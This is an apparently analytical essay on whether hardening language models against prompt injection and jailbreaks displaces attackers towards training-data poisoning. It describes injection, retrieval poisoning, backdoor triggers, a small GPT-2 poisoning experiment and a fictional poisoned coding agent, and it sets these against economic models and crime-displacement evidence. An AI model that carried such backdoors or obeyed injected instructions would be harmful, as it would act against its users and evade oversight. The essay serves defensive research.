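# Do stronger defences against prompt attacks push attackers towards poisoning training data?

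## Runtime attacks, training attacks and the displacement claim

A large language model generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It learns to do this from an enormous body of writing, most of which its developer copies from the public web. After training, it processes users' questions, emails, documents, web pages and the output of other programs. Attackers can therefore try to influence it through the text it is trained on or the text it is given during use. Developers have worked hard to block attacks during use. The displacement claim is the worry that, as they succeed, attackers will turn to the training data instead.

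### One piece of text on two paths

An attacker could post a paragraph on a public web page, worded so that a language model will take it as an instruction, for example to recommend a certain product or send the user's files to a stranger.

The short path is to attack a model that has already been trained. Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise a web page. The software fetches the page and adds it to the model's context, the text available to the model as it writes its answer. The model may then obey a paragraph an attacker has planted there as if the user had typed it. This is a prompt injection, an attack in which a model follows instructions hidden in material it reads, against its user's interest. The taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), attributes the weakness to data and instructions reaching a language model through the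 same channel, much the same flaw that has let attackers slip commands into databases for decades.

A jailbreak also works through the context, but the attacker is the user, who writes a prompt that gets the model to give help its developer trained it to refuse. Jailbreaks and prompt injections are both runtime attacks, made through text that a finished model processes during use. Neither changes the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. The attacker can often see within seconds whether an attempt worked, and try again.

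The long path begins with a crawler, a program that copies web pages in bulk. The developer's filters then remove duplicates and pages that look worthless, and may remove the planted paragraph too. If the paragraph stays, it enters pretraining, the first and largest training stage, which gradually adjusts the model's weights to better predict the text of the corpus. NIST cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion weights might need 11 trillion tokens (word fragments) of text. In post-training, the developer first trains the model on examples of ideal answers. People then compare alternative answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their preferences. Reinforcement learning then trains the main model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. These later datasets are much smaller and more carefully chosen than the web crawl, and training on them can overwrite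 what the model learned from the planted paragraph.

On the long path, no model follows the paragraph as an instruction. Training on it only makes the model slightly more likely to produce similar text, so an effective injection is not necessarily effective as poison. An attacker targeting the training set would rather plant examples of the behaviour they want. This is data poisoning, which means placing or altering training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. If the behaviour appears only with a certain text or circumstance, it is a backdoor, and that text or circumstance is its trigger. A backdoored model can pass ordinary tests that do not include the trigger.

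In *I'm worried about adversarial training data*, the blogger vgel describes a small poisoning experiment. vgel fine-tuned GPT-2, a very small early model, on 51,760 questions and answers, mixing in 100 copies of one exchange that recommended a made-up app. The resulting model recommended the app when the question was reworded, and even when the user asked how to get a flight to New York. Ten copies did not produce the effect reliably. The model was tiny and had no defences, so the result is weak evidence about current systems, but it illustrates the difference between poison count and poison rate, which writers often confuse. The count is the number of poisoned documents, here 100. The rate is their share of the training set, here about 0.2 per cent. If the same 100 copies had gone into a set a thousand times larger, the count would have been the same but the rate would have been close to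 zero. Whether the attack would still work depends on which of the two matters.

Access also differs between stages of training. As vgel points out, an attacker can target pretraining data just by posting on the public internet. In *AI Integrity*, a policy report on tampering with AI systems, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) call this a "spray and pray" operation, since an outside attacker controls neither whether the text passes the filters nor how it affects the model if it does. The chance that text placed on the web ends up in a finished corpus is its inclusion probability. Post-training data is mostly private, so they think an attacker generally needs an insider, except when developers train on users' ratings, which outsiders can manipulate. NIST adds that developers may gather instructions and preferences from large numbers of people, which gives outsiders somewhat more access.

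Retrieval poisoning shares features with both runtime and training attacks. Many assistants look things up while they work, in a search index or a company's document store, and an attacker can plant text there for the model to find. Like poisoned training data, the text is planted in advance and can affect many users. But it doesn't change the model's weights, and deleting the document ends the attack. NIST treats the ability to change documents that a model will take in at runtime as a separate capability from control of training data. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) makes the same distinction, grouping retrieval poisoning with prompt injection. On that reading, an attacker who gives up on injecting instructions and plants false documents in a search index has switched from one runtime attack to another, not to poisoning training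 data.

Researchers use the term "data poisoning" loosely. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), a study of jailbreak detection, applies it to steering a conversation with false premises or gradually escalating requests. By the definitions above, those are jailbreaks, and anyone who counted them as poisoning would see displacement where none had happened.

### Four attackers

Whether an attacker would switch methods depends on their goal. NIST sorts attackers' goals into disrupting a system, making it produce what the attacker wants, extracting private information, and getting round restrictions on its use. For the question of displacement, it is easier to consider four individual attackers.

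Poisoning is a poor fit for jailbreakers, who want forbidden help immediately, because they would have to plant text and wait for a future model to train on it, and it might not work. A backdoor can still serve as a universal jailbreak for anyone who knows the trigger, and Banerjee and Aarne cite a 2025 case of roughly this kind involving the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. But it is quicker to download an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are public, and retrain it until it stops refusing. If commercial chatbots become hard to jailbreak, this is an obvious alternative, provided the open model is capable enough for the job.

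The hijacker wants control of someone else's agent, a model that can act by sending messages, running code or spending money. Prompt injection suits this because it can reach a chosen victim. Poisoning reaches everybody who uses the model, so the hijacker needs a trigger to pick out the target, and the trigger still has to be delivered, perhaps in a file that the agent opens. In that case the two attacks are complements, each making the other more useful, whereas the displacement claim treats them as substitutes. Banerjee and Aarne open with a fictional scenario, set in 2028, in which Chinese intelligence poisons a coding agent so that it writes exploitable bugs into American software. The operatives have to do much more than post on the web, since they first steal engineers' credentials to learn how the developer's filters work.

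The persuader wants to change what models say about a product, a person or a war. Training data attracted this attacker from the start, because one successful attack reaches every user of the model. vgel predicted a new kind of spam written for models instead of people, and compared the incentive to search-engine optimisation, the trade of pushing pages up search rankings. That argument doesn't depend on how hard prompt injection is. The persuader can also use retrieval poisoning, a runtime attack that works faster than poisoning training data.

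The saboteur wants to make a model less capable or less reliable. Runtime attacks can overload a service with requests that need a lot of computation, but lasting damage to the model has to come through its training or its weights, so here too stronger runtime defences would displace few attacks. Banerjee and Aarne think such sabotage is unlikely at the levels of AI capability they considered, but expect it to become plausible as AI becomes central to weapons.

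So the displacement claim applies most naturally to jailbreakers and hijackers, the two kinds of attacker for whom poisoning is less useful. Banerjee and Aarne also leave financially motivated criminals off their list of likely poisoners, because tampering with a model pays badly compared with ransomware or data theft. If they are right, thieves who can no longer get past defences against prompt injection would be more likely to return to older kinds of theft than to start poisoning training data. States, however, have the money and patience for poisoning, and could well pursue both methods at once, however hard either becomes.

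### The claim in four parts

In criminology, displacement means that offenders switch to another target, place, time or method because someone has made the first one harder. The opposite effect is diffusion of benefits, in which a defence also reduces attacks it was not aimed at. Stronger defences against prompt attacks could have either effect. For example, a filter that checks a model's output for dangerous content might stop a jailbreak, but it might also stop a backdoor meant to release the same content, which would make poisoning less attractive too.

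Put in a form that evidence could bear on, the displacement claim has four parts:

1. Runtime attacks have become costlier. An attacker now needs more tries, skill or money to get the same result than before.
2. Poisoning is feasible. Text that an attacker can actually place gets into training data and still changes the model's behaviour after filtering and post-training.
3. Poisoning serves the same aims, at least for attackers who would otherwise have used a prompt.
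4. Attackers have in fact moved, and the hardening is the reason.

The claim is true only if all of them hold. The first three together describe an opportunity, and people often leave opportunities unused. The word "reason" in the last part also matters, because poisoning could become more common for other causes. Banerjee and Aarne expect adversaries to try harder to tamper with models as the models grow more capable and governments come to rely on them. That would produce more poisoning even if prompt attacks stayed as easy as they are now.

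NIST assesses the feasibility of poisoning differently for two kinds of system. Its chapter on older, predictive systems calls poisoning difficult to mount in the real world because the attacker needs control over training. Its chapter on generative models describes web-scale data collection as a large attack surface and says poisoning may be practical. The assessments differ mostly because outsiders can tamper with training data drawn from the web, but not with the internal records a company might use to train a classifier.

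### Who makes the claim

Hardly anyone has stated the displacement claim outright. It is mostly an inference from the general security rule that attackers look for the weakest point. The works that come close don't make the full claim, and they differ in what they leave out.

The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an expert review of research on AI risks, probably comes closest to making the displacement claim. It notes that developer-reported success rates for prompt injection have been falling slightly, though attackers who get ten tries still succeed about half the time. It also notes that as few as 250 malicious documents can make a model misbehave on certain prompts, so poisoning could take far fewer resources than building robust defences. This doesn't show that attackers will switch, because it compares the attacker's resources with the defender's. A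 switch depends on how much effort poisoning takes an attacker compared with a prompt attack, and a prompt attack that succeeds about half the time within ten tries still takes little effort.

*Inference-Layer Security* (2026) includes a table of attack stages that lists filters as defences for prompts but no defences for the training corpus or the weights, because both are frozen by the time a model is served. A developer training the next model can still filter the corpus, so the table does not show that attackers should prefer the stages without listed defences. The paper also claims that interventions at the serving stage generalise across types of attack, which, if true, favours diffusion of benefits over displacement.

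Security vendors have made bolder claims. Palo Alto Networks' *6 Predictions for the AI Economy* named data poisoning as a new frontier of attacks for 2026. In a later review, *Cybersecurity in 2026* (2026), the company judged the problem even more pronounced than it had predicted. However, it had forecast a shift away from stealing data, and did not link that shift to stronger defences against prompt attacks.

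Practitioners' rankings do not show poisoning on the rise either. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes lists of leading software risks, updated its list for language-model applications in August 2026. Prompt injection stayed first, while the software-security company ReversingLabs (2026) noted that data and model poisoning had fallen to fifth. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that prompt injection would not make the top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP attributes the low count to teams working hard to stop it, so that fewer clean exploits reach public databases. That explanation fits the part of the displacement claim that says defences make prompt attacks harder, but it does not show whether attackers switched to other methods, or to which ones. The ranking itself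 reflects what practitioners worry about.

### Why poisoning is hard to define and measure

Testing the claim means comparing runtime attacks with training attacks, and training attacks are much harder to measure. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists seven difficulties that researchers face in defining, solving and evaluating attacks on language models. Of the six research areas the paper covers, only poisoning has all seven.

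One difficulty is defining success. In older image classifiers, a backdoor tied a trigger to a wrong label, which anyone could check. A poisoned language model might spread misinformation or give harmful advice, and researchers have to judge case by case whether it has done so. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the attacker's intended behaviour appears. This rate means little without the number of tries allowed per case, and for poisoning it also depends on when researchers test the model. Rando and colleagues point out that later training is often meant to remove the very behaviour an attacker plants, so a backdoor that is obvious after pretraining may be gone by the time the model is released.

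Poisoned documents are also hard to count. Web corpora are full of copies and near-copies, so it is unclear what counts as a separate document, and developers rarely publish what they trained on. To show that poison caused a behaviour, a researcher should train the same model twice, with and without the poison, but a single training run of a leading model can cost millions of dollars. Experimenters therefore use smaller models or a single stage of training, and they need a separate argument that the results carry over to leading models trained in full.

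Outsiders can test prompt attacks directly on a commercial model, although Rando and colleagues warn that unannounced updates make even these results hard to reproduce. Outsiders looking for poisoning usually see only the finished model. If it behaves normally, perhaps nobody tried to poison it, filters removed the poisoned text, post-training overwrote its effect, or nobody has yet typed the trigger.

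## Economic theory of when an attacker would switch

Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment*, an essay from 1968 reprinted in 1974, sets out economists' standard account of how criminals decide what to do. It assumes that a person commits an offence if they expect more utility (satisfaction of any kind, not only money) from it than from using the same time and resources in some other way. On this view, criminals have the same basic motives as everyone else but face different benefits and costs.

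Under Becker's theory, if a defence makes an offence less rewarding, the offender should turn to their second choice. That might be another crime, legal work or nothing at all, so the theory predicts displacement only when the second choice is another crime that is still rewarding.

### Which offences can replace each other

The criminologists Derek Cornish and Ronald Clarke argued in *Understanding Crime Displacement* (1987) that offenders switch only between offences with similar demands and rewards. The relevant features, which they called choice-structuring properties, include how much an offence pays and how soon, what skill and equipment it takes, and how risky it is. A shoplifter who can no longer steal from one shop may well try another, but is unlikely to take up cheque fraud. Hesseling concludes in *Displacement*, a review of the empirical studies, that offenders are most likely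 to move to targets they already know or to crimes that share these properties.

Vehicle theft illustrates both outcomes. After steering locks became standard on new British cars in 1971, thieves took more of the older cars that lacked them, a nearly identical offence. But in a study of motorcycle theft and helmet laws, Mayhew, Clarke and Elliott suggest that stealing a car or bicycle may not offer the same mix of drawbacks and benefits as taking a motorcycle on impulse.

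By this standard, jailbreaking and poisoning are very different offences. They differ in speed and in the skills they require. Someone with no technical training can copy a jailbreak from a forum, whereas poisoning pretraining data requires some knowledge of how developers collect and filter text. Prompt injection is a little closer to poisoning, since both can involve planting text on web pages, but it is closer still to retrieval poisoning. Search-engine spam is probably the existing trade most like poisoning, since spammers already publish pages in bulk, wait for a crawler and accept that most pages will achieve nothing.

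### The iterated weakest link

In 2009, Rainer Böhme and Tyler Moore presented the best-known formal model of attackers moving from one weakness to the next. They give a short version in Böhme and Moore (2010). In the model, a defender owns an asset that an attacker can get at in several ways, each with its own countermeasure. The defender knows what the countermeasures cost but has only a rough idea of what each attack costs the attacker, who knows exactly.

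The game runs in rounds:

1. The defender chooses which countermeasures to pay for.
2. The attacker finds the cheapest attack that is still open, and carries it out if it is profitable.
3. The defender sees which attack it was and can block it before the next round.
4. The attacker moves on to the next cheapest attack, again only if it is profitable.

This is pure displacement, and Böhme and Moore had a real case in mind, the movement of card fraud after British banks introduced PINs. But in their model, displacement eventually stops. Their numerical example has 25 possible attacks. The cheapest costs the attacker $15,000, and each of the others costs $1,000 more than the one before. An attack costs the defender $25,000. If the defender knows all this, the best policy is to block 11 attacks, after which no attacks happen, even though 14 remain open. Assuming the attacker gains what the defender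 loses, attacks stop because the twelfth would cost $26,000 and bring in only $25,000.

Uncertainty changes the defender's best policy. With moderate uncertainty, a defender who has only one chance to invest should block 12 attacks, while one who can respond later should start with 9 and let attackers reveal the remaining weak points. The second defender suffers attacks in 6.1 per cent of rounds, compared with 2.4 per cent for the first, but earns a return on security spending of 53 per cent rather than 31. Waiting to see what attackers do therefore makes more sense for prompt filters, which can often be repaired quickly, than for training data, where a developer who discovers a backdoor may have to retrain the model.

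Three assumptions make the economic model a poor fit for attacks on language models. It assumes that every attack on the asset is worth the same, but prompt attacks and poisoning bring different rewards at different times. It also assumes that a countermeasure blocks an attack completely, whereas defences against prompt attacks have so far only made them harder. Finally, it assumes that the attacker knows what each attack costs, which is doubtful for poisoning because even the developer may not know whether planted text would have any effect.

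### Attacks that scale

A weakest-link analysis also does not easily explain why so few people come to harm online, since most internet users neglect basic precautions. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), a Microsoft Research report, argues that someone who attacks the public en masse must make a profit across all the targets together, so the outcome depends on the sum of everyone's defences. Knowing the name of a customer's dog may occasionally get an attacker into that customer's bank account, but finding out a million dogs' names would cost far more than it earned.

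Cormac Herley, also of Microsoft Research, had developed the economics behind this in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010). He distinguished scalable attacks, whose cost hardly rises with the number of people attacked, from targeted attacks, which take some effort for each victim. Spam is scalable. Sending ten million phishing emails costs barely more than sending five million, according to *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*, Threatpost's report on Herley's work.

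Herley writes the attacker's reward as the number of people attacked, times the yield (the share of them who fall for it), times the average value of a victim. A targeted attacker reaches far fewer people and has to make up for it in yield or value. Suppose a spammer reaches 10,000 times as many people. If the targeted attacker picks victims worth 1,000 times as much, they still need ten times the yield to match the spammer's reward. Personalising an attack does not raise the yield enough by itself. In one experiment Herley cites, generic phishing emails fooled 16 per cent of recipients and personalised ones fooled 72 per cent, only four and a half times as many. So targeted attackers need victims who are unusually valuable and easy to identify.

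Herley's later *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* adds the costs of finding suitable victims and of turning access into money. If one target in 10,000 is worth attacking and the attacker needs one attack in 20 to pay off, they must find a visible feature that is 500 times as common among the good targets as among the rest. Stolen passwords are also hard to turn into money, because banks can reverse most transfers. Thieves therefore need "money mules", who receive the stolen money and pass it on irreversibly, and there are never enough of them.

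Both prompt attacks and poisoning can be scalable. An injection written for one company's email agent is targeted, but one on a popular web page may reach thousands of agents, and a jailbreak can spread by copy and paste. Poisoning pretraining data is an extreme case of a scalable attack, since planting the text takes the same effort whether a thousand people use the finished model or a hundred million. This is a large advantage, but only to an attacker who wants many victims. Herley also points out that scalable attacks are hard to hide, because anything that reaches millions of people alerts defenders and rival criminals.

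### A switching calculation

A simple calculation brings these ideas together. A single runtime attack has an expected payoff of

p × B − c

where p is the chance that it succeeds, B is the value of a success to the attacker, and c is the cost of the attack, including the attacker's time and any risk of punishment. One attack may involve several tries, as long as c covers them all. An attacker who makes n such attacks can expect n times this amount.

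A training attack has an expected payoff, T, of

T = i × s × t × N × B × dᵐ − C

Here i, the inclusion probability, is the chance that enough of the planted text gets into the corpus to have an effect, and s is the chance that the effect then survives post-training. N is the number of victims the model reaches, and t is the share of them whose model meets the trigger. The attack takes m months to pay off, and d is the value today of a dollar that arrives in a month, so dᵐ discounts the reward for the delay. C is the total cost of the poisoning operation.

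An attacker who has to choose will prefer poisoning when T is greater than n × (p × B − c). The two are equal when the cost of a runtime attack reaches the switching point

c* = p × B − T ÷ n

Runtime attacks stop being profitable when c rises above p × B. If poisoning would lose money, T is negative and c* is higher than p × B, so the attacker gives up before c reaches c*. If poisoning is more profitable than even a free prompt attack, c* is below zero, and the attacker would poison the data however weak the runtime defences were. Raising the cost of prompt attacks can therefore cause a switch only if poisoning is profitable but less so than a free prompt attack.

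The jailbreaker from the previous section wants a forbidden answer today, whereas the hijacker wants control of as many agents as possible. The hijacker can either attack 10,000 agents by prompt injection or try to poison a model that a million agents use. These numbers are illustrative.

| Symbol | Meaning | Jailbreaker | Hijacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | value of one success | $100 | $20 |
| p | chance that a runtime attack succeeds | 0.5 | 0.05 |
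| c | cost of a runtime attack | $5 | $0.10 |
| n | number of runtime attacks | 1 | 10,000 |
| i | chance that enough text enters the corpus | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| s | chance that the effect survives post-training | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| t | share of victims whose model meets the trigger | 1 | 0.05 |
| N | victims reached | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| d | value today of a dollar in a month | 0.5 | 0.944 |
| m | months until the attack pays off | 12 | 12 |
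| C | cost of the poisoning operation | $6,000 | $6,000 |

The jailbreaker expects $45 from a runtime attack. For poisoning, N is 1 because only the jailbreaker, who can type the trigger, benefits from the backdoor. Poisoning would cost $6,000 and bring an expected $2 before any discount for delay, or far less than a cent after it. The switching point is therefore about $6,050, but the jailbreaker will give up once a jailbreak costs more than $50, so no rise in c would make them switch to poisoning. Perfect patience wouldn't change this, because they would still have nobody to share the $6,000 cost with.

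The hijacker currently expects to make $9,000 from prompt injection. Poisoning would capture 1,000 agents on average, worth $20,000. The year's delay halves that, and subtracting the $6,000 cost leaves $4,000. The two attacks are equally profitable when an injection costs 60 cents. If stronger defences raise that cost from 10 cents to 70, prompt injection makes only $3,000 and the hijacker does better by poisoning. Halving the success rate of injections from 5 per cent to 2.5, with the cost still at 10 cents, would also make the two attacks equally profitable.

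This result is sensitive to the inclusion probability. With the other numbers fixed, the cost of prompt injection affects whether the hijacker chooses poisoning only if that probability is between 6 and 16 per cent. Below that range poisoning loses money, and above it the hijacker would poison even if injections were free. The result is just as sensitive to s and t, which enter the calculation in the same way, so the case for displacement depends on several quantities that have to be measured.

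The outcome also depends on which runtime defences the developer adds. A filter that recognises injected instructions lowers p and does not change the payoff from poisoning. But suppose a monitor that blocks an agent's dangerous actions halved both p and the chance of a backdoor working. Prompt injection would still earn the hijacker $4,000, but poisoning would now lose $1,000, so the monitor would produce a diffusion of benefits.

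The poisoning operation is much riskier for the attacker than prompt injection, which a comparison of averages does not show. Ten thousand separate injections, each with a 5 per cent chance of success, will almost certainly capture about 500 agents. The poisoning operation has a 2 per cent chance of capturing 50,000 agents and a 98 per cent chance of capturing none. A thief who needs a steady income might reject poisoning even if it paid better on average. A government could fund many poisoning operations and wait for one to succeed.

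The switching point matters only to an attacker who lacks the money or time to use both methods. For any other attacker, poisoning is worthwhile whenever T is positive, regardless of the cost of prompt attacks.

### When poisoning needs a prompt

This section has so far treated prompt attacks and data poisoning as substitutes, meaning that a rise in the cost of one leads attackers to use the other more. They can also be complements, in which case a rise in the cost of one leads attackers to use both less.

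Whether attackers who want to hijack agents would switch to poisoning training data depends on the trigger. If it is rare, such as a meaningless string of characters, they have to poison the data and then deliver the trigger to each agent themselves.

Suppose the trigger works on nine in ten of the agents it reaches, compared with one in twenty for an ordinary injection, and each delivery costs 10 cents. With 10,000 deliveries and the other numbers unchanged, poisoning breaks even when the backdoor has about a 7 per cent chance of getting into the finished model. The hijacker in the example has only a 2 per cent chance. If stricter controls on what agents read raise the cost of a delivery to $10, the break-even chance rises to 15 per cent, so this stronger runtime defence makes poisoning less attractive.

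Defences against prompt injection differ in whether they also obstruct a backdoor's trigger. A filter trained to spot suspicious instructions may miss a trigger that contains no instruction. The filter then makes ordinary injections harder without making the trigger harder to deliver, so a backdoor becomes more valuable as a way past the filter. Controls that keep untrusted text away from the agent obstruct both injections and triggers.

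If a backdoor responds to ordinary text, such as a common topic or type of task, the attacker does not have to deliver the trigger, because users type it themselves. Such a backdoor can substitute for prompt injection, even if the attacker does not know who the victims are. Researchers have tested triggers of this kind in experiments. But a trigger that many people type by accident also makes the backdoor easier to discover, which is Herley's point about the visibility of scalable attacks. Raising t therefore also raises the chance that the developer notices and removes the backdoor.

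### Quitting, waiting and choosing another model

The hijacker has options besides injection and poisoning, and will switch to poisoning only if it is better than all of them. Considering more options can therefore only make that switch less likely.

One option is to quit or do less. *Step 12*, a guide for crime analysts from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, points out that bank robbers don't need a fixed amount of money from crime. If robbery becomes harder, they may commit fewer robberies and live on less. In *Bridging Information Security and Environmental Criminology Research to Better Mitigate Cybercrime*, Ife, Davies and colleagues (2019) argue that computer security should learn from environmental criminology, where most studies have found that displacement is far from inevitable.

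The hijacker could also wait. Developers release new models often, and each release may bring new weaknesses. Suppose injections now cost 70 cents and the hijacker thinks a new technique might cut that back to 10 cents in two months. The old profit of $9,000, discounted for two months, is worth about $8,000 today, twice what poisoning offers. Waiting is the better choice if the hijacker thinks the chance of this is above one half, even if they would earn nothing otherwise. Poisoning takes a year in this example, so it is a poor choice for anyone who expects today's defences to fail sooner.

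The hijacker can also attack a different model. If they found 5,000 agents running on a less protected model, where injections still cost 10 cents, they would make $4,500, again more than they would make from poisoning. For the jailbreaker, the obvious alternative is still an open-weight model.

How far attackers move between models also depends on where the users are. *Cybersecurity and Market Share in Digital Ecosystems with Network Externalities* (Arce, 2026) analyses a game between two competing platforms, their users and hackers. Better security attracts users to a platform, and a larger share of users attracts hackers because they can operate at a greater scale. More security can therefore either reduce or increase the incentive to attack. The paper considers platforms such as office software and social networks, which become more valuable to each user as others join, so the result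 may be weaker for chatbots. But if many businesses chose the assistant with the best defences against prompt injection, N would rise for anyone trying to poison it. This would be a second way for stronger runtime defences to encourage poisoning, even if prompt attacks were no harder on other models.

Poisoning has the advantage that one operation could affect several models, because their developers may copy the same public web page. The chance of success may differ between models, so the attacker would add up the expected gain from each, but would pay for the planted text only once.

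### Ignorance, habit and falling rewards

The calculation assumes attackers know all these quantities, but an outsider can only guess at i and s. Nor can an outsider easily learn from failure, because when the model behaves normally, the attacker cannot tell which step went wrong. Two attackers with the same aims and budget could reasonably disagree about whether poisoning is worthwhile. Published experiments reduce this uncertainty, so they might encourage poisoning even if runtime defences stay the same.

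Habit keeps attackers using the methods they know. An experienced prompt injector has tools, contacts and a feel for what works, none of which would help much with poisoning training data. C could include the effort of learning a new method, but an attacker who has never considered poisoning will not make the calculation at all. Habit can also delay a switch and then make it permanent, because an attacker who has learned a new method has less reason to go back if the old one becomes easy again.

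Poisoning becomes much more attractive if somebody else pays that cost. A criminal group that sold poisoning as a service could spread C across many customers, including jailbreakers who could never justify it alone. The customers would not need the skill or patience to run the operation, but they would still have to wait for a poisoned model or buy access to a backdoor that already worked.

The calculation also assumes that B stays the same however many attacks succeed, but Herley's work suggests that it would fall. He found that mass attacks lower the value of what criminals steal. Each infected computer is worth less when many criminals control large numbers of them, and stolen bank passwords are of little use without enough money mules. A hijacker who suddenly controlled 50,000 agents would face the same problem. If they could make money from only 5,000 before the developer found out,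 the expected revenue from poisoning would fall from $10,000 to $1,000, and the operation would lose $5,000.

Money is a poor measure of B for some attackers. A persuader may value a small shift in what millions of people read, and an intelligence service may value access to a single ministry more than access to any number of bank accounts. For such attackers, B can be so large that C hardly matters. Their choice then depends on which method can reach the target, and a rise in the cost of prompt attacks would affect it only if it made those attacks practically impossible.

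## Evidence from other crime and from payment fraud

Criminologists have tested for displacement for decades, mostly by checking where burglars, thieves and drug dealers go when a place becomes harder to work in. They distinguish six types, which Smith, Wolanin and Worthington (2003), in *e-Crime Solutions and Crime Displacement*, applied to computer crime:

- spatial: the offender goes somewhere else
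- temporal: the offender waits for a better time
- target: the offender picks a softer victim
- tactical: the offender commits the same crime by another method
- offence: the offender takes up a different crime
- perpetrator: new offenders replace those who stopped

The claim about poisoning most closely matches tactical displacement, because an attacker who stops injecting prompts and poisons training data to hijack the same agents has switched tactics but not targets. An attacker who takes a jailbreak to a less protected model has switched targets instead. Researchers have studied tactical displacement much less than spatial displacement.

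### How often crime moves

Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of projects that made particular crimes harder to commit. Many evaluators had looked for several side effects, so the reviewers had more than 570 separate checks to work with. They found signs of displacement in 26 per cent of these and of diffusion of benefits in 27 per cent. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* gives the results by type:

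| Type | Checks | Displacement | Diffusion of benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Offence | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Tactical | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Temporal | 31 | 36% | 16% |

The usual summary, that diffusion is about as likely as displacement, holds only because benefits often spread to neighbouring streets. In the other four types taken together, evaluators saw displacement in 28 per cent of checks and diffusion in 17 per cent, so the summary is too optimistic for a defender who worries about a change of method. But the tactical figures come from only 49 checks, and few of those evaluations could reliably detect such a change. The reviewers also counted any evidence "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, so the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* recommends treating the percentages as a general guide.

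CREST, a British research centre on security threats, reviewed studies published up to March 2021. Sixty-nine of them tried to measure displacement, and 38 of those (55 per cent) found some form of it. Thirty-three tried to measure diffusion, and 30 of those (91 per cent) found it. CREST concludes that diffusion is more likely, but the two percentages come from different sets of studies, and researchers may be more likely to report on diffusion when they have already noticed it. Only three studies found a change of tactics, two among burglars facing better-secured homes and one among pirates facing better-guarded ships.

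To measure spatial displacement, researchers usually compare three areas. Suppose extra patrols begin in one district, and burglaries there fall from 100 a year to 60. A buffer area surrounds the district, and displaced burglars would most likely go there. The control area is a similar place too far away for the patrols to affect. If burglary in the control area fell by 10 per cent over the same period, the district would probably have had 90 burglaries without the patrols, so they prevented 30. Burglaries in the buffer area stayed at 100 a year, but without displacement they should have fallen to 90 too, so about 10 of the 30 burglaries prevented in the district probably moved there, leaving a net reduction of 20.

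A common measure, the weighted displacement quotient, divides the buffer area's change by the district's, both relative to the control area. Here it is 10 ÷ −30, or about −0.33. A value of −1 would mean that displacement cancelled the gain, and a positive value would mean that the benefit spread to the buffer area, which is called diffusion. In the 13 evaluations where Guerette and Bowers could compare spatial displacement with the gain, the displacement was smaller on average.

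This method can easily miss displacement. Burglars may travel beyond the buffer area or switch to an offence that victims rarely report. They may also take longer to adapt than the study lasts. When one scheme blocked access to the backs of houses, burglars came in through the front more often after a delay, but crime in the area still fell substantially. To measure a move from prompt attacks to poisoning, researchers would need several years of reliable counts of poisoning attempts to serve as the buffer.

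Fraudsters don't always switch to other crimes when one becomes harder, either. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, new identity checks greatly reduced cheque fraud in Sweden, and researchers who looked at a range of other crimes found no sign of displacement.

### What the chip blocked

The best-known case of apparent displacement in fraud followed the introduction of chips in payment cards. A magnetic stripe gives a shop's terminal the same data every time, so a thief who copies the data can make a working counterfeit. A chip produces a new code for each transaction, which makes copied data almost useless at a terminal that requires the chip. Most countries also required a PIN, to stop people using lost or stolen cards. But the chip gives no protection when a buyer types a card number into a website or reads it over the phone. Banks call fraud in these purchases card-not-present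 fraud, and most of it now happens online.

France had chips on all its bank cards by 1994, Britain switched between 2002 and 2006, and Australia began in 2008. The United States came last, and its card networks used a financial incentive instead of a legal requirement. Hayashi, Markiewicz and Minhas (2018) describe the incentive in *The Initial Effects of EMV Migration on Chargebacks in the United States*. Before October 2015, the bank that issued a card generally bore the loss from in-store fraud. From then on, the shop bore the loss from a counterfeit card if the bank had issued a chip card and the shop had no terminal that could read it. If both had adopted the chip, or neither had, the bank still paid. Petrol stations had until October 2020 to switch.

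*The Future of U.S. Fraud in a Post-EMV Environment* (King, 2019), a paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, reports that in-person fraud on American cards fell from 12.2 cents per $100 spent in 2015 to 9.3 cents in 2016, while remote fraud rose from 15.5 cents to 18.7. A rough estimate from King's totals is that, if both rates had stayed at their 2015 levels, in-person fraud in 2016 would have been about $0.9 billion higher and remote fraud about $0.8 billion lower. The two amounts are similar, as they would be if almost all the blocked fraud had moved to remote purchases. However, this is only one year's change, and the totals do not show whether the same people were responsible.

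Some fraudsters kept using counterfeit cards and looked for terminals that still read the magnetic stripe. Hayashi and colleagues found that banks were reclaiming more money from petrol stations for in-person fraud, although the new rule did not yet apply there. The researchers suggest that fraudsters were exploiting the stripe while they still could.

Counterfeiting also lasted longer in the United States than elsewhere. Fumiko Hayashi of the Kansas City Fed calculated debit-card fraud rates up to 2021. On networks that traditionally ask for a PIN, counterfeit fraud fell from 3.2 cents per $100 in 2015 to 1.7 cents. On networks run by companies such as Visa and Mastercard, it fell from 9.0 cents to 6.6 in 2017, then rose to 9.1, possibly because chip terminals still accepted the stripe if the chip seemed broken, which let counterfeiters bypass the chip. In France and Australia, the rate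 in 2021 was about 0.1 cents.

In Britain, counterfeit fraud had fallen to £47.6 million by 2010, and UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) puts it at £4.7 million in 2025. Remote-purchase fraud grew significantly between 2010 and 2017, peaked at £506 million in 2018 and was £424 million in 2025. In Australia, counterfeit fraud fell from A$30.9 million in 2017 to A$5.5 million in 2021, according to *Australian Payment Fraud 2022* (2022) by AusPayNet, the payments industry body. Card-not-present fraud there rose from A$476 million in 2017 to A$816 million in 2024.

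### Displacement or more online shopping?

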